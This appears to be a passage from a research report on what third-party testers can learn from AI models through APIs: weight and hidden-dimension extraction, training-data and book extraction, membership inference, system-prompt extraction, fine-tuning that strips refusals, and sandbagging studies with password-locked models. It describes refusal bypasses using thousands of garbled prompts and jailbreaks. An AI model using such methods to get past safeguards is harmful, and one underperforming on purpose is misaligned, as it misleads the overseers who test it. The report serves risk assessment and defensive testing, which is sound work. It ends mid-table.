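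| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the output matrices of Ada and Babbage for less than $20 in total. It did not extract the other three matrices, to protect OpenAI's weights, and at OpenAI's request it did not publish the hidden dimension of either GPT-3.5 model. The paper's main estimate, that extracting GPT-3.5-turbo's matrix would cost under $2,000, applies to the cheaper of the two versions. Despite the low prices, the method needed a lot of traffic. Ada's matrix took up to 20 million queries, and the team estimated that a GPT-3.5 model would take up to 400 million.

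Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from the model and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They concluded that the true dimension was probably 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the measured dimension and designers usually choose powers of two. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker, because Babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536 and two LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656, none of which is a power of two. The measurement supports a maximum of about 4,650, and 4,096 is a reasonable guess below it.

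### How developers changed their APIs

Both teams relied on two API features that were harmless separately. One returned the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores (logits) of chosen tokens, for example to stop a model from using certain words. Together, the two features gave customers enough information to work out the full list of logits.

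In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini's team describes how the companies responded. The researchers had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited the use of log probabilities and logit bias together, which made the method much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

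Providers have tightened their APIs further since then. According to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, most commercial APIs now return a log probability only for the token the model picked, and no longer offer logit bias. Posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that access varies by model. In one thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report getting an error message that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, but one of them still received some from GPT-5.1. In another, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that one GPT-5 chat model accepted logit bias but did not return log probabilities. These customer reports cover only particular models on particular days, so before a test, a developer would have to check what its own API returns for the exact model and account the tester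 will use.

Carlini and colleagues proposed other defences too. A developer could add random noise to the logits, although this makes them less useful to honest customers, or pad the output matrix with dummy columns so that the model looks wider than it is. They demonstrated the padding on GPT-2 Small, which then appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. A rival therefore can't be certain that the hidden dimension it measures is the true one.

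Finlayson and colleagues thought developers had no need to change anything. They considered the image a useful signature because even slight retraining alters it. If a model's logits change while its image stays the same, the developer has probably edited its hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If the image changes too, the output matrix has changed. With full probabilities, a government's testers could confirm that the model they tested in March was the one that went on sale in June. A developer that withholds probabilities prevents this check, and would need to offer the testers some other proof that it had not swapped the model.

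### How much of a model the output matrix is

The output matrix contains V × h weights, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. LLaMA 65B, an open model with 65 billion weights, has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden dimension of 8,192. Its output matrix therefore has

32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million weights,

or 0.4% of the model. Because the mixing table G remains unknown, the method recovers less than that. G has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, about 67 million, which leaves 195 million numbers' worth of real information, or 0.3% of the model.

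The output matrix holds a smaller share of the weights in larger models. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the share is 1.9%. A model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 and the same hidden dimension of 8,192 would have 819 million weights in its output matrix, or 0.08% of the total.

This fraction is not enough to run the model, because the other layers produce the hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered, though they thought it might help with other attacks or reveal how a company's fine-tuning service works. They also saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, because it depends on the layer being a single multiplication. The layers beneath contain other kinds of steps, and even one of these is enough to make the method fail.

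### Attempts to recover a whole network

A separate line of research aims to recover every weight in a network. Carlini and colleagues trace the study of model stealing to a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and others on stealing models through prediction APIs. By 2020, several teams could recover small networks almost exactly. These networks used ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As an input changes, the output of such a network follows straight lines with bends. Each bend marks the point where one artificial neuron switches on or off, and the positions of the bends reveal the weights.

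The early methods required exact numerical outputs. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) described a method that needs only the network's final label, such as "dog" or "car". It took several hours on a single processor core to recover a network with 100,000 parameters. Another team argued in 2025 that the work needed for such attacks grows at a manageable, polynomial rate as networks get larger. But *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that some neurons are almost always on, and that a single one can halt the attack until the attacker finds an input that switches it off. Such inputs become exponentially harder to find as networks get deeper.

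Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why none of this worked on commercial language models:

- Language models accept tokens, so an attacker cannot nudge the input by a tiny amount and watch what changes.
- They use functions other than ReLU.
- They include components, such as attention, that the methods could not handle. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one.
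- They are vastly larger.
- Their outputs have limited precision.

In 2026 researchers overcame some of these obstacles in the laboratory. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, published in January, analyses how to recover the weights of attention layers in a simplified setting that it describes as having no immediate implications. By December, Zheng, Chen and Dong had recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that a language model repeats dozens of times (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, 2026). Their largest block had just over a million weights. The method succeeded in all 72 runs, including those in the low-precision arithmetic that language models commonly use, where the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%.

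That result deals with the obstacles posed by the functions, the components and the precision, but two others remain. Zheng and colleagues could feed the block any lists of numbers they chose, while a customer can send only tokens, and they received the block's raw numerical output, which no text API returns. They also knew the design in advance and filled the block with random weights instead of trained ones. A model with a trillion weights is about a million times larger than their block, and it stacks many blocks, so each one hides the output of the one before it.

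The query count can understate how much data the method needs. Recovering the million-weight block took about 268,000 queries, or roughly one for every four weights. But each query returned 256 precise numbers, so the method collected about 65 numbers for every weight it recovered.

Zheng and colleagues propose to work next on several connected blocks, position information (which tells a model the order of its tokens) and larger blocks from trained models. They report that another team had already recovered small artificial models with several layers in November, using much more precise arithmetic and more detailed outputs. Within a year, researchers went from recovering parts of a block to recovering a whole one. Zheng and colleagues also used AI assistants for some of their proofs and code, which may speed up further progress. A developer should check the latest results before each test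 instead of relying on the previous year's judgement.

### What response times and plain answers reveal

A tester who gets no probabilities can still time the answers. A model takes longer to read a long prompt than a short one, and the extra time depends partly on the number of layers and the hidden dimension. Ellis and colleagues used this difference to estimate the depth and size of open models. For models with at least three billion weights, both estimates were off by about 53% on average. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%.

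Timing takes only about 10 million tokens per model, but it requires an initial estimate of the hidden dimension. Ellis and colleagues estimated this from the single log probability that some APIs still return. Their average error across 32 models was 23%, and they were exactly right for four. The measurement typically took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 even at $1 per million. The American agencies accused the Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens, so measuring one model's hidden dimension this way could require far more traffic than those campaigns. No safety test would need close to that many tokens, and the developer would notice.

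The timing estimates would probably be worse for a leading commercial model. The largest model in the study had 30 billion weights, and the researchers ran the models themselves. They did not test the timing method across different serving arrangements or on deployed mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The Qwen 3.5 family needed its own calibration. Spreading a model across many chips and mixing one customer's requests with others' also adds delays that the method does not account for.

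Response times can also reveal what type of architecture a model has. Many providers store the work their model has done on recent prompts, so a new prompt with the same opening gets a faster answer. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used these timing differences to infer that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching, was probably a decoder-only transformer. OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture. A decoder-only transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so it can reuse its work on a shared opening.

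Gu and colleagues also found seven providers, including OpenAI, that shared cached computation between customers, so a fast reply can reveal to one customer that another has recently sent the same prompt. A government that tests a model with secret questions about weaknesses in its hospitals would therefore have its own reason to ask for a separate system.

The simplest way to estimate a model's size requires only its text output. A model can't work out obscure facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its weights, and larger models tend to store more of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then estimated the sizes of closed models from their scores.

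| Model | Score (%) | Estimated weights | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

These ranges are so wide that even a fourfold difference, such as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, could be an error. The estimates above a trillion are the least certain, because Li had only two open models of that size for comparison. Refusals to answer also lower a model's score, which makes it look smaller. Li attributes Opus 4.8's much lower estimate than earlier Opus models to more frequent refusals, not fewer weights. A developer that relaxed the model's refusals for a test could therefore make such estimates more accurate.

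Li notes that outsiders also estimate a model's size from its price and speed. Those estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, mostly because outsiders don't know what hardware the company uses. They can still be narrower than the estimates from factual questions, and anyone can make them once a model is on sale. Models that give the same wrong answers to obscure questions tend to share weights or ancestry. Li compared wrong answers in this way and concluded that OpenAI had substantially retrained each successive GPT-5 release.

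### What a rival would gain

The hidden dimension alone does not determine a model's size. In the design that Ellis and colleagues assume, which follows Meta's Llama models, each layer has about 13h² weights, where h is the hidden dimension. A model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, a vocabulary of 128,000 and 32 layers would have about 8 billion weights, including the vocabulary tables at its input and output. With 80 layers it would have more than 18 billion, and a mixture-of-experts model could have many times more. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion weights for each token, because most known models with the hidden dimension they estimated for it did, but they could not rule out a much larger total.

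Knowing the hidden dimension would not help a Chinese company build a better model either. Its engineers choose from the same few standard sizes, and they can study the published designs of large open models, including Chinese ones. They lack knowledge of how an American developer selected its training data, in what order it trained the model and which experiments failed, and the hidden dimension reveals none of this. Finlayson and colleagues similarly concluded that knowing it would not improve a competitor's model.

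A good estimate of total size would be somewhat more useful to a government. It would indicate roughly how much an American developer spends on training and running its models, and so how far export controls on chips are holding China back. Testing a public model would add almost nothing to what customers can already estimate, but a tester with access to an unreleased model could learn before anyone else that it was ten times larger than the last generation. A smaller increase would be hard to distinguish from estimation error. Questions about obscure facts would also look out of place in a test of hacking skills, and the developer could see them in its logs.

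Testers still cannot extract the rest of the weights. If they receive only text, the amount of information it can carry puts a firm limit on any method. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 16 trillion bits, so a tester would need nearly a trillion tokens even if every token carried the maximum information about the weights. Suppose the hospital test's 2,000 runs produced 100,000 tokens each, which is a generous estimate. Those 200 million tokens could carry at most 3.3 billion bits, or 0.02% of the file. Even if the file could be compressed losslessly to a tenth of its size, the share would be only 0.2%. This limit on copying the weights does not apply to distillation.

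Full probabilities remove that protection. Each list of probabilities contains as much information as the final hidden vector, which might have 8,192 numbers in a large model. At 16 bits per number, the same 200 million tokens could carry 26 trillion bits, more than the whole file. No known method could turn these lists into the weights of a large model, but a tester can keep them for years while the methods improve. That is a stronger reason to withhold them than anything a rival could do with a hidden dimension today.

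## Judging what the outputs reveal about training data

A model's outputs can contain traces of its training data. A tester might recover passages word for word, find out whether the developer used a particular document, or estimate how much of the training text was code, books or Chinese. Testers might also extract the hidden instructions that the developer puts at the start of each conversation, which aren't training data but leak in a similar way. Researchers have recovered nearly complete books from commercial models, but most tests of whether a particular document was used do little better than chance.

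### Recovering passages word for word

Models are most likely to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the weights, from extraction, which happens only when the model reproduces a memorised passage in an output. A model may therefore have memorised passages that nobody has yet extracted.

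An early demonstration used GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had GPT-2 generate large amounts of text, then picked out passages to which it gave an unusually high probability compared with the probability a second model gave them. Both models would give a common phrase a high probability, but a model should give a stranger's phone number a low one unless it has stored the number. OpenAI confirmed that over 600 of the 1,800 passages they picked were exact copies of training text. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address and phone number.

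In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) had no access to ChatGPT's training data, so they searched nine terabytes of public web text for the model's outputs. They counted a match when 50 tokens in a row also appeared in that text. Under ordinary prompts, matches made up only 0.02% of 50 million tokens from ChatGPT, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the same chat training. The team then found a prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational behaviour and sometimes recite training text. The Decoder reported that about $200 of queries produced more than 10,000 different examples. In a follow-up, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, an overlapping team (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) recovered thousands of examples with two methods that undo a model's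 chat training.

When 404 Media searched online for some of the ChatGPT passages, it found them on CNN, Wikipedia, fan wikis, blogs and pages of legal terms. This mix of sources partly reflects how the researchers confirmed their findings. They could recognise a passage only if they already had a copy, so they would have missed a licensed medical textbook that was not in their nine terabytes. Their counts are minimum figures for that reason, and also because querying a model may not draw out everything it has memorised. The researchers generated several hundred billion tokens with an open model called GPT-Neo and still recovered only 35% of the passages they knew it had memorised.

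If the model copied web text at ChatGPT's ordinary rate of 0.02%, the 200 million tokens assumed for the hospital test would include about 40,000 copied tokens, or some 30,000 words. The true number could be very different, because an agent on a hacking task writes mostly commands and code, and the model would be much newer.

### How long a match has to be

Two writers can produce the same five words by chance, so researchers need a minimum length before they treat a match as evidence of memorisation. Cooper gives the usual standard as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Each added word multiplies the number of ways the sentence could have continued, so a long match by chance is extremely unlikely.

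A lower threshold can change the result completely. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, gave GPT-4o summaries of passages from 81 books and asked it to write them out in full. They counted matches as short as five words, added up over 100 attempts at each passage. By that measure, the unmodified model reproduced 7.4% of the average book. Yet it never wrote more than 26 consecutive words of any of them, so by the usual standard it reproduced nothing. (Liu and colleagues report far higher figures after fine-tuning, which Cooper disputes.)

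The prompts can inflate the count as well. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk to the marsh, a capable model may produce a sentence from the book just by following the summary. Cooper recommends a negative control, which means running the same procedure on books published after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorised those, so any matches are false alarms.

### Recovering books from commercial models

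The strongest recent evidence meets these standards. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models, using only text outputs (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they tried up to 10,000 garbled versions of the request. Once the model complied, they kept asking for more until it refused, it reached the end of the book or the budget ran out. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

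These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Garbled requests before it complied | Share of book recovered (%) | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8 | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8 | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3 | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0 | 821 | $1.37 |

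The table does not rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each one and reported the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have stored more than that chapter.

Harry Potter is also an unusually easy target. The team mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had already memorised heavily, and most of their attempts still recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of four books, two of them out of copyright. The procedure failed on all four models for one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, and for the negative control, a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended.

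Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the method in September 2025 and found that it still worked on some of their systems that December. The models are now more than a year old, so a developer would have to repeat the experiment on the model it plans to offer. The experiment would cost little, and the developer could run it without the safeguards that an outsider has to bypass.

### Testing whether the developer used a document

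A tester who already has a document may want to know whether it was in the training data. A Chinese ministry, for example, might suspect that an American company had trained a model on a leaked internal report. Researchers call this kind of test membership inference. The simplest method measures the probability the model assigns to the document's words, since training on a text raises that probability. Some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, so some methods compare the result with a second model's or with how much a file-compression program can shrink the document.

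Researchers usually score these methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training set. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on open models with up to 12 billion weights. None reached 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub, where the best scored 0.72.

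"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" gives two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a document was in a model's training data. First, developers train large models on enormous datasets and usually go through them only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Second, documents overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared somewhere in it, and for GitHub code the figure was 76.9%. The training data may therefore contain much of a document's text without containing the document itself.

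Earlier studies had reported scores of around 0.8, but many had compared old documents with new ones. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-training documents. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple program with no access to the model could detect the articles' age from their words alone, well enough to pick out 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

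Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking a copy of a model partway through training. They compared text the model had already processed with text it had not yet reached in the same shuffled queue. Six published methods scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and none was significantly better than guessing.

A method that needs much more computation does work to some extent. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of their own, some with a given document and some without it, to learn what difference the document made. Under typical training conditions, the method always scored below 0.7, and it scored 0.553 on their largest model, which had about a billion weights. A rival could not use this method on a leading American model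 without training many models of similar size.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) pools weak evidence from many paragraphs or documents into a single score. This could help a publisher check whether a developer used its whole archive. However, the researchers calibrated the method with 1,000 documents known to be in the training data and 1,000 known not to be, and an outsider rarely has such a list for a closed model. Most methods also need the model's probabilities for the document's own words, which commercial APIs seldom return. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method that needs only text and does about as well on open models as methods with full access. Those methods do poorly in fair comparisons, so matching them is a modest achievement, but it means that withholding probabilities does not rule out such tests.

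Documents that a developer adds in a later round of training are easier to detect. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports scores of 0.74 and 0.77 for fine-tuning data in two Llama models. On the smaller model, the method caught 12.4% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Even that error rate would mislead a tester searching a large archive. If the developer had used 100 of 10,000 candidate documents, the method would correctly flag about 12 and wrongly flag 99, so roughly eight out of nine flagged documents would be false positives.

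### Estimating the mix of sources from the tokenizer

Most leading companies treat the proportions of code, books and different languages in their training text as a trade secret, because finding a good mix takes many costly experiments. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer can reveal its approximate mix by publishing its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

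Developers usually build a tokenizer from a large sample of text. A program starts with single bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times or more. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so anyone who reads the list knows which pair was most common at each step.

Each merge limits what the mix could have been. If α_i is the share of source i in the sample, and c_i(p) is how often pair p appears in a fixed amount of that source, then the pair m that the program merged must satisfy

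Σ_i α_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ_i α_i c_i(p) for every other pair p.

Take a made-up example with two sources. In a million characters of English, "th" appears 30,000 times and a semicolon followed by a new line never appears. In a million characters of code, "th" appears 5,000 times and the semicolon pair 20,000 times. If the program merged the semicolon pair first and code's share of the sample is a, then

20,000a ≥ 30,000(1 − a) + 5,000a,

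so a is at least two-thirds. Thousands of such limits together leave very little room for error. When Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixes of 112 languages, its estimates were typically off by about a hundredth of a percentage point. For five types of English text, such as books and academic papers, the typical error was a little over one percentage point.

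They then applied it to commercial tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Estimated mix |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code |
| Claude | About 60% code |
| GPT-4o | 39% languages other than English |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% languages other than English |

These figures describe the sample used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. A developer may design a tokenizer with future models in mind, or reuse an old one for a new model, as Meta partly did when it extended GPT-3.5's tokenizer for Llama 3. Testers also can't tell from the mix which web pages the developer discarded, or how much of the text another model wrote.

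The method requires no queries. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate their bills, and in those cases a safety test reveals nothing extra. If an unreleased model has a new tokenizer, the developer can withhold the tokenizer file from the testers.

### Reading the hidden instructions

A model can repeat its hidden instructions as easily as anything else in the conversation. OpenAI's password test showed that hidden instructions can appear in a reasoning trace even when the final answer leaves them out. A tester can also question the model in different ways and piece together the replies.

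*Just Ask* (2026) automated this questioning with an AI agent and reports success on all 41 models it tried. The researchers did not have the real instructions, so they checked whether repeated attempts gave similar text. For OpenAI's o1, the agreement score between different methods was 0.87 out of 1. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the real instructions, because a model can make up the same plausible instructions twice. The 41 models also include open ones such as Microsoft's Phi-4, which has no hidden instructions unless the company serving it adds some. Where there were none, the agent may have collected a description of the model's trained habits.

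A more controlled approach is to write the instructions first and then try to extract them. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) did this and found that extraction became less accurate as the instructions grew longer and more structured, and when the attacker could see only part of the output. Commercial AI agents often have long, structured instructions, so results from short ones probably exaggerate the risk.

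Hidden instructions might help a rival design a similar product or find gaps in the safeguards, but would do little to help it train a model. Volunteers also publish collections of leaked instructions from well-known products. For a test of dangerous abilities, the developer can often leave out its product's instructions and let the testers write their own.

### What the leaked data would be worth to a rival

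Most of the text researchers have recovered would be nearly worthless to a Chinese developer. The nine terabytes that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues searched came from four datasets made for training language models, and a company can download those far more cheaply than it can extract them from ChatGPT at two cents a passage. Personal details might interest an intelligence service, but those in the published experiments came from public web pages.

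Books and licensed archives are worth more, though mainly as large collections. Liu and colleagues note that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books to train Claude. Recovering Harry Potter from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $120. At that rate, a million books would cost $120 million, and most would come out as fragments or not at all. A rival could instead buy and scan the books itself. A licensed archive that is not for sale to Chinese buyers would be harder to replace, but none of these experiments tried to recover one from a commercial model.

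The most valuable data is usually the smaller set that a developer uses in the later stages of training, including problems and solutions written by paid experts. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues come closest to measuring how much of this data leaks. They prompted OLMo 2, an open model whose developer has published its training data, with only the markers that open a user's turn in a conversation. Those markers appeared only in the later training data, so the model wrote questions and answers much like the ones from that stage.

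Few of the outputs were exact copies. In one case the model reproduced a multiplication problem and its worked solution but changed some of the wrong answer choices. Barbero and colleagues therefore used a second AI model to compare meanings, and they estimate that ordinary text matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the leaked examples. Comparing meanings is less clear-cut than a 50-token match, because two standard algebra problems can resemble each other without one being copied from the other.

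To test whether the recovered examples were useful, the researchers also trained one model on about 930,000 of them and another on the original set, which was roughly the same size. The model trained on recovered data scored higher on a set of school arithmetic problems (78% against 74%) but much lower on following precise instructions (50% against 66%). In a separate experiment, the researchers recovered questions that a developer had used for reinforcement learning, some of them word for word. This was unexpected because reinforcement learning rewards the model for its answers and does not train it to write the questions.

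This method depends on controlling the markers, which closed models' APIs add automatically. Barbero and colleagues think an outsider might be able to imitate the markers, but they did not try it on a closed model. Their experiments therefore show that expert-written examples can leak from a model, but not that a tester with ordinary query access could get them. Hayes and colleagues found that a document is easier to detect if the developer trains on it more than once, as developers often do with small, valuable sets. But they found no link between how easily they could detect a document and how easily they could extract it.

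There is even less evidence about recipes for synthetic data, the training examples that developers generate with other models. A recipe consists of the prompts, the choice of models and the rules for discarding bad results. The examples themselves contain few signs of any of these. A tester who recovered some examples could copy their format and perhaps guess at the prompts. None of these studies tried to reconstruct a whole recipe from a model's outputs.

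A hacking test is unlikely to reveal text from books or web pages, because its prompts do not ask for it. Recovering Harry Potter from Claude took 480 requests to continue the text, which would stand out in the logs of a hacking test. The test is more likely to reveal expert-written material on hacking. If the developer paid security specialists to write example solutions, the AI model's answers may follow them closely, and the testers would collect those answers during normal testing.

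The developer can measure this better than anyone else because it has the training data. Before the test, it can run similar tasks and search the outputs for 50-token matches with its licensed and expert-written material. It should compare meanings as well, since exact matching missed most of the leaked examples in OLMo 2.

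## Deciding whether to allow fine-tuning

The estimates so far assume that testers query the model as the developer supplies it. Fine-tuning access lets testers change the model first, so they can measure abilities that its refusals would hide. But they also receive answers the original model would have withheld, and possibly more of the training data.

### How an outsider trains a model it never holds

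Fine-tuning a hosted model takes four steps:

1. The tester uploads a file of examples, usually pairs of a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give.
2. The developer's software trains an adapted copy of the model on those examples. To save memory, it often leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers that alter the model's behaviour.
3. The service reports on the training and keeps the finished copy on the developer's computers.
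4. The tester queries the adapted copy through the API, like any other model.

OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a reference page for programmers, lists commands for starting, pausing, resuming, cancelling and monitoring a training job, but none for downloading the model's weights. The developer can delete the fine-tuned copy when the test ends, though the tester keeps the outputs it has collected.

OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it also excluded those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from January 6, 2027 no customer will be able to start a new job. After that, all the exposure from any fine-tuning access OpenAI gives a tester will be beyond the baseline of what paying customers can do. Other developers set their own terms, so each has to work out its own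 baseline.

How to interpret a fine-tuned model's score also depends on whether the original model is closed. If criminals cannot fine-tune a closed model, the fine-tuned copy's score is roughly an upper limit on what they could get from the model with a very good jailbreak. If the developer plans to publish the weights, anyone will be able to fine-tune the model, so the fine-tuned copy is close to what attackers will have. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for testing models that users can modify.

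### What a refusal can hide

OpenAI measured the difference in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a budget of millions of dollars.

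| Test | Did the original model refuse? | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on creating a biological threat | Always, so it scored about 0% | Above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Rarely | Still below the experts |
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Never | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Never | 0% without hints, as before |

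A tester who saw only the model's 0% on the first test could have concluded that it knew nothing useful about biological weapons. But fewer refusals do not explain the whole gain after training, because the researchers also trained the model on biology data and taught it to use a web browser better. When they trained it only to stop refusing, refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities.

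In the hacking tests, fine-tuning changed little because the model had no refusals to remove. A team running a hacking test should count refusals before it asks for fine-tuning. Newer models may refuse more. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers switched off system-level safeguards on closed American models to reduce refusals. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals hid little of its capability.

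Testers can also get past a refusal without fine-tuning. When competitors' models refused the biological questions, OpenAI's researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers.

A model can also perform below its ability without openly refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and trained some of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to identify which ones. It judged one of the five models correctly without training access and two with it.

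Fine-tuning was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every sandbagging model recovered its full performance. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, which made it hard to tell them apart from those that were. This matters less when testing for dangerous abilities, because the tester mainly wants to know the highest score the model can reach.

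Only some types of training removed the sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing did not, and neither did training them on tasks where they were already doing their best. These results may overstate how well fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides an ability for reasons of its own. Their tasks also had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks do not.

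Testers may eventually have an alternative to fine-tuning that involves no training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal values while it runs restored hidden abilities as well as fine-tuning did on multiple-choice tests of eleven password-locked models, the largest with 32 billion weights. This method requires access to the model's internals, so the developer of a closed model would have to apply it for the tester.

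### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Very little training can weaken a model's refusals. According to Liu and colleagues, Xiangyu Qi and others showed in 2023 that ten harmful examples could be enough, and that even harmless data could weaken refusals somewhat. A developer therefore cannot assume that a fine-tuned copy will still refuse just because the tester's examples were screened for dangerous content. For example, a Chinese team that only wanted to teach an American model the commands of the team's testing software might end up with a copy that refused less.

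Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jan Betley and others in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave on unrelated subjects. A fine-tuned copy can therefore show what a model is able to do, but it is a poor guide to how the released version will behave.

### Whether the adapted copy is a better teacher

A student model learns nothing about a task from a refusal, so a fine-tuned copy that answers is a better teacher wherever the original model refuses. Where the original already answers, the gain from fine-tuning is doubtful. OpenAI's engineers barely raised gpt-oss's hacking scores with their best training methods, so a tester's smaller training job is unlikely to make a leading model much better at hacking.

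The tester could, however, train the copy to give answers that are more useful for training a student model, for example by explaining each step. Student models learn much more from worked reasoning than from bare answers, so this could undo part of the benefit of hiding the reasoning trace. The size of this effect is uncertain because the distillation experiments described earlier did not compare an adapted copy with its original as a teacher, and the copy's explanations might not match its hidden reasoning.

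### More memorised text

Models that recite little of their training data in ordinary use can recite much more after fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for $3 and GPT-4 for $30 through OpenAI's API, using 1,000 examples. They then counted copied tokens by the 50-token standard described earlier, excluding any text in the fine-tuning examples.

| Model | Copied tokens before (%) | Copied tokens after (%) | Outputs with a copied passage, before (%) | Outputs with a copied passage, after (%) |
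|---|---|---|---|---|
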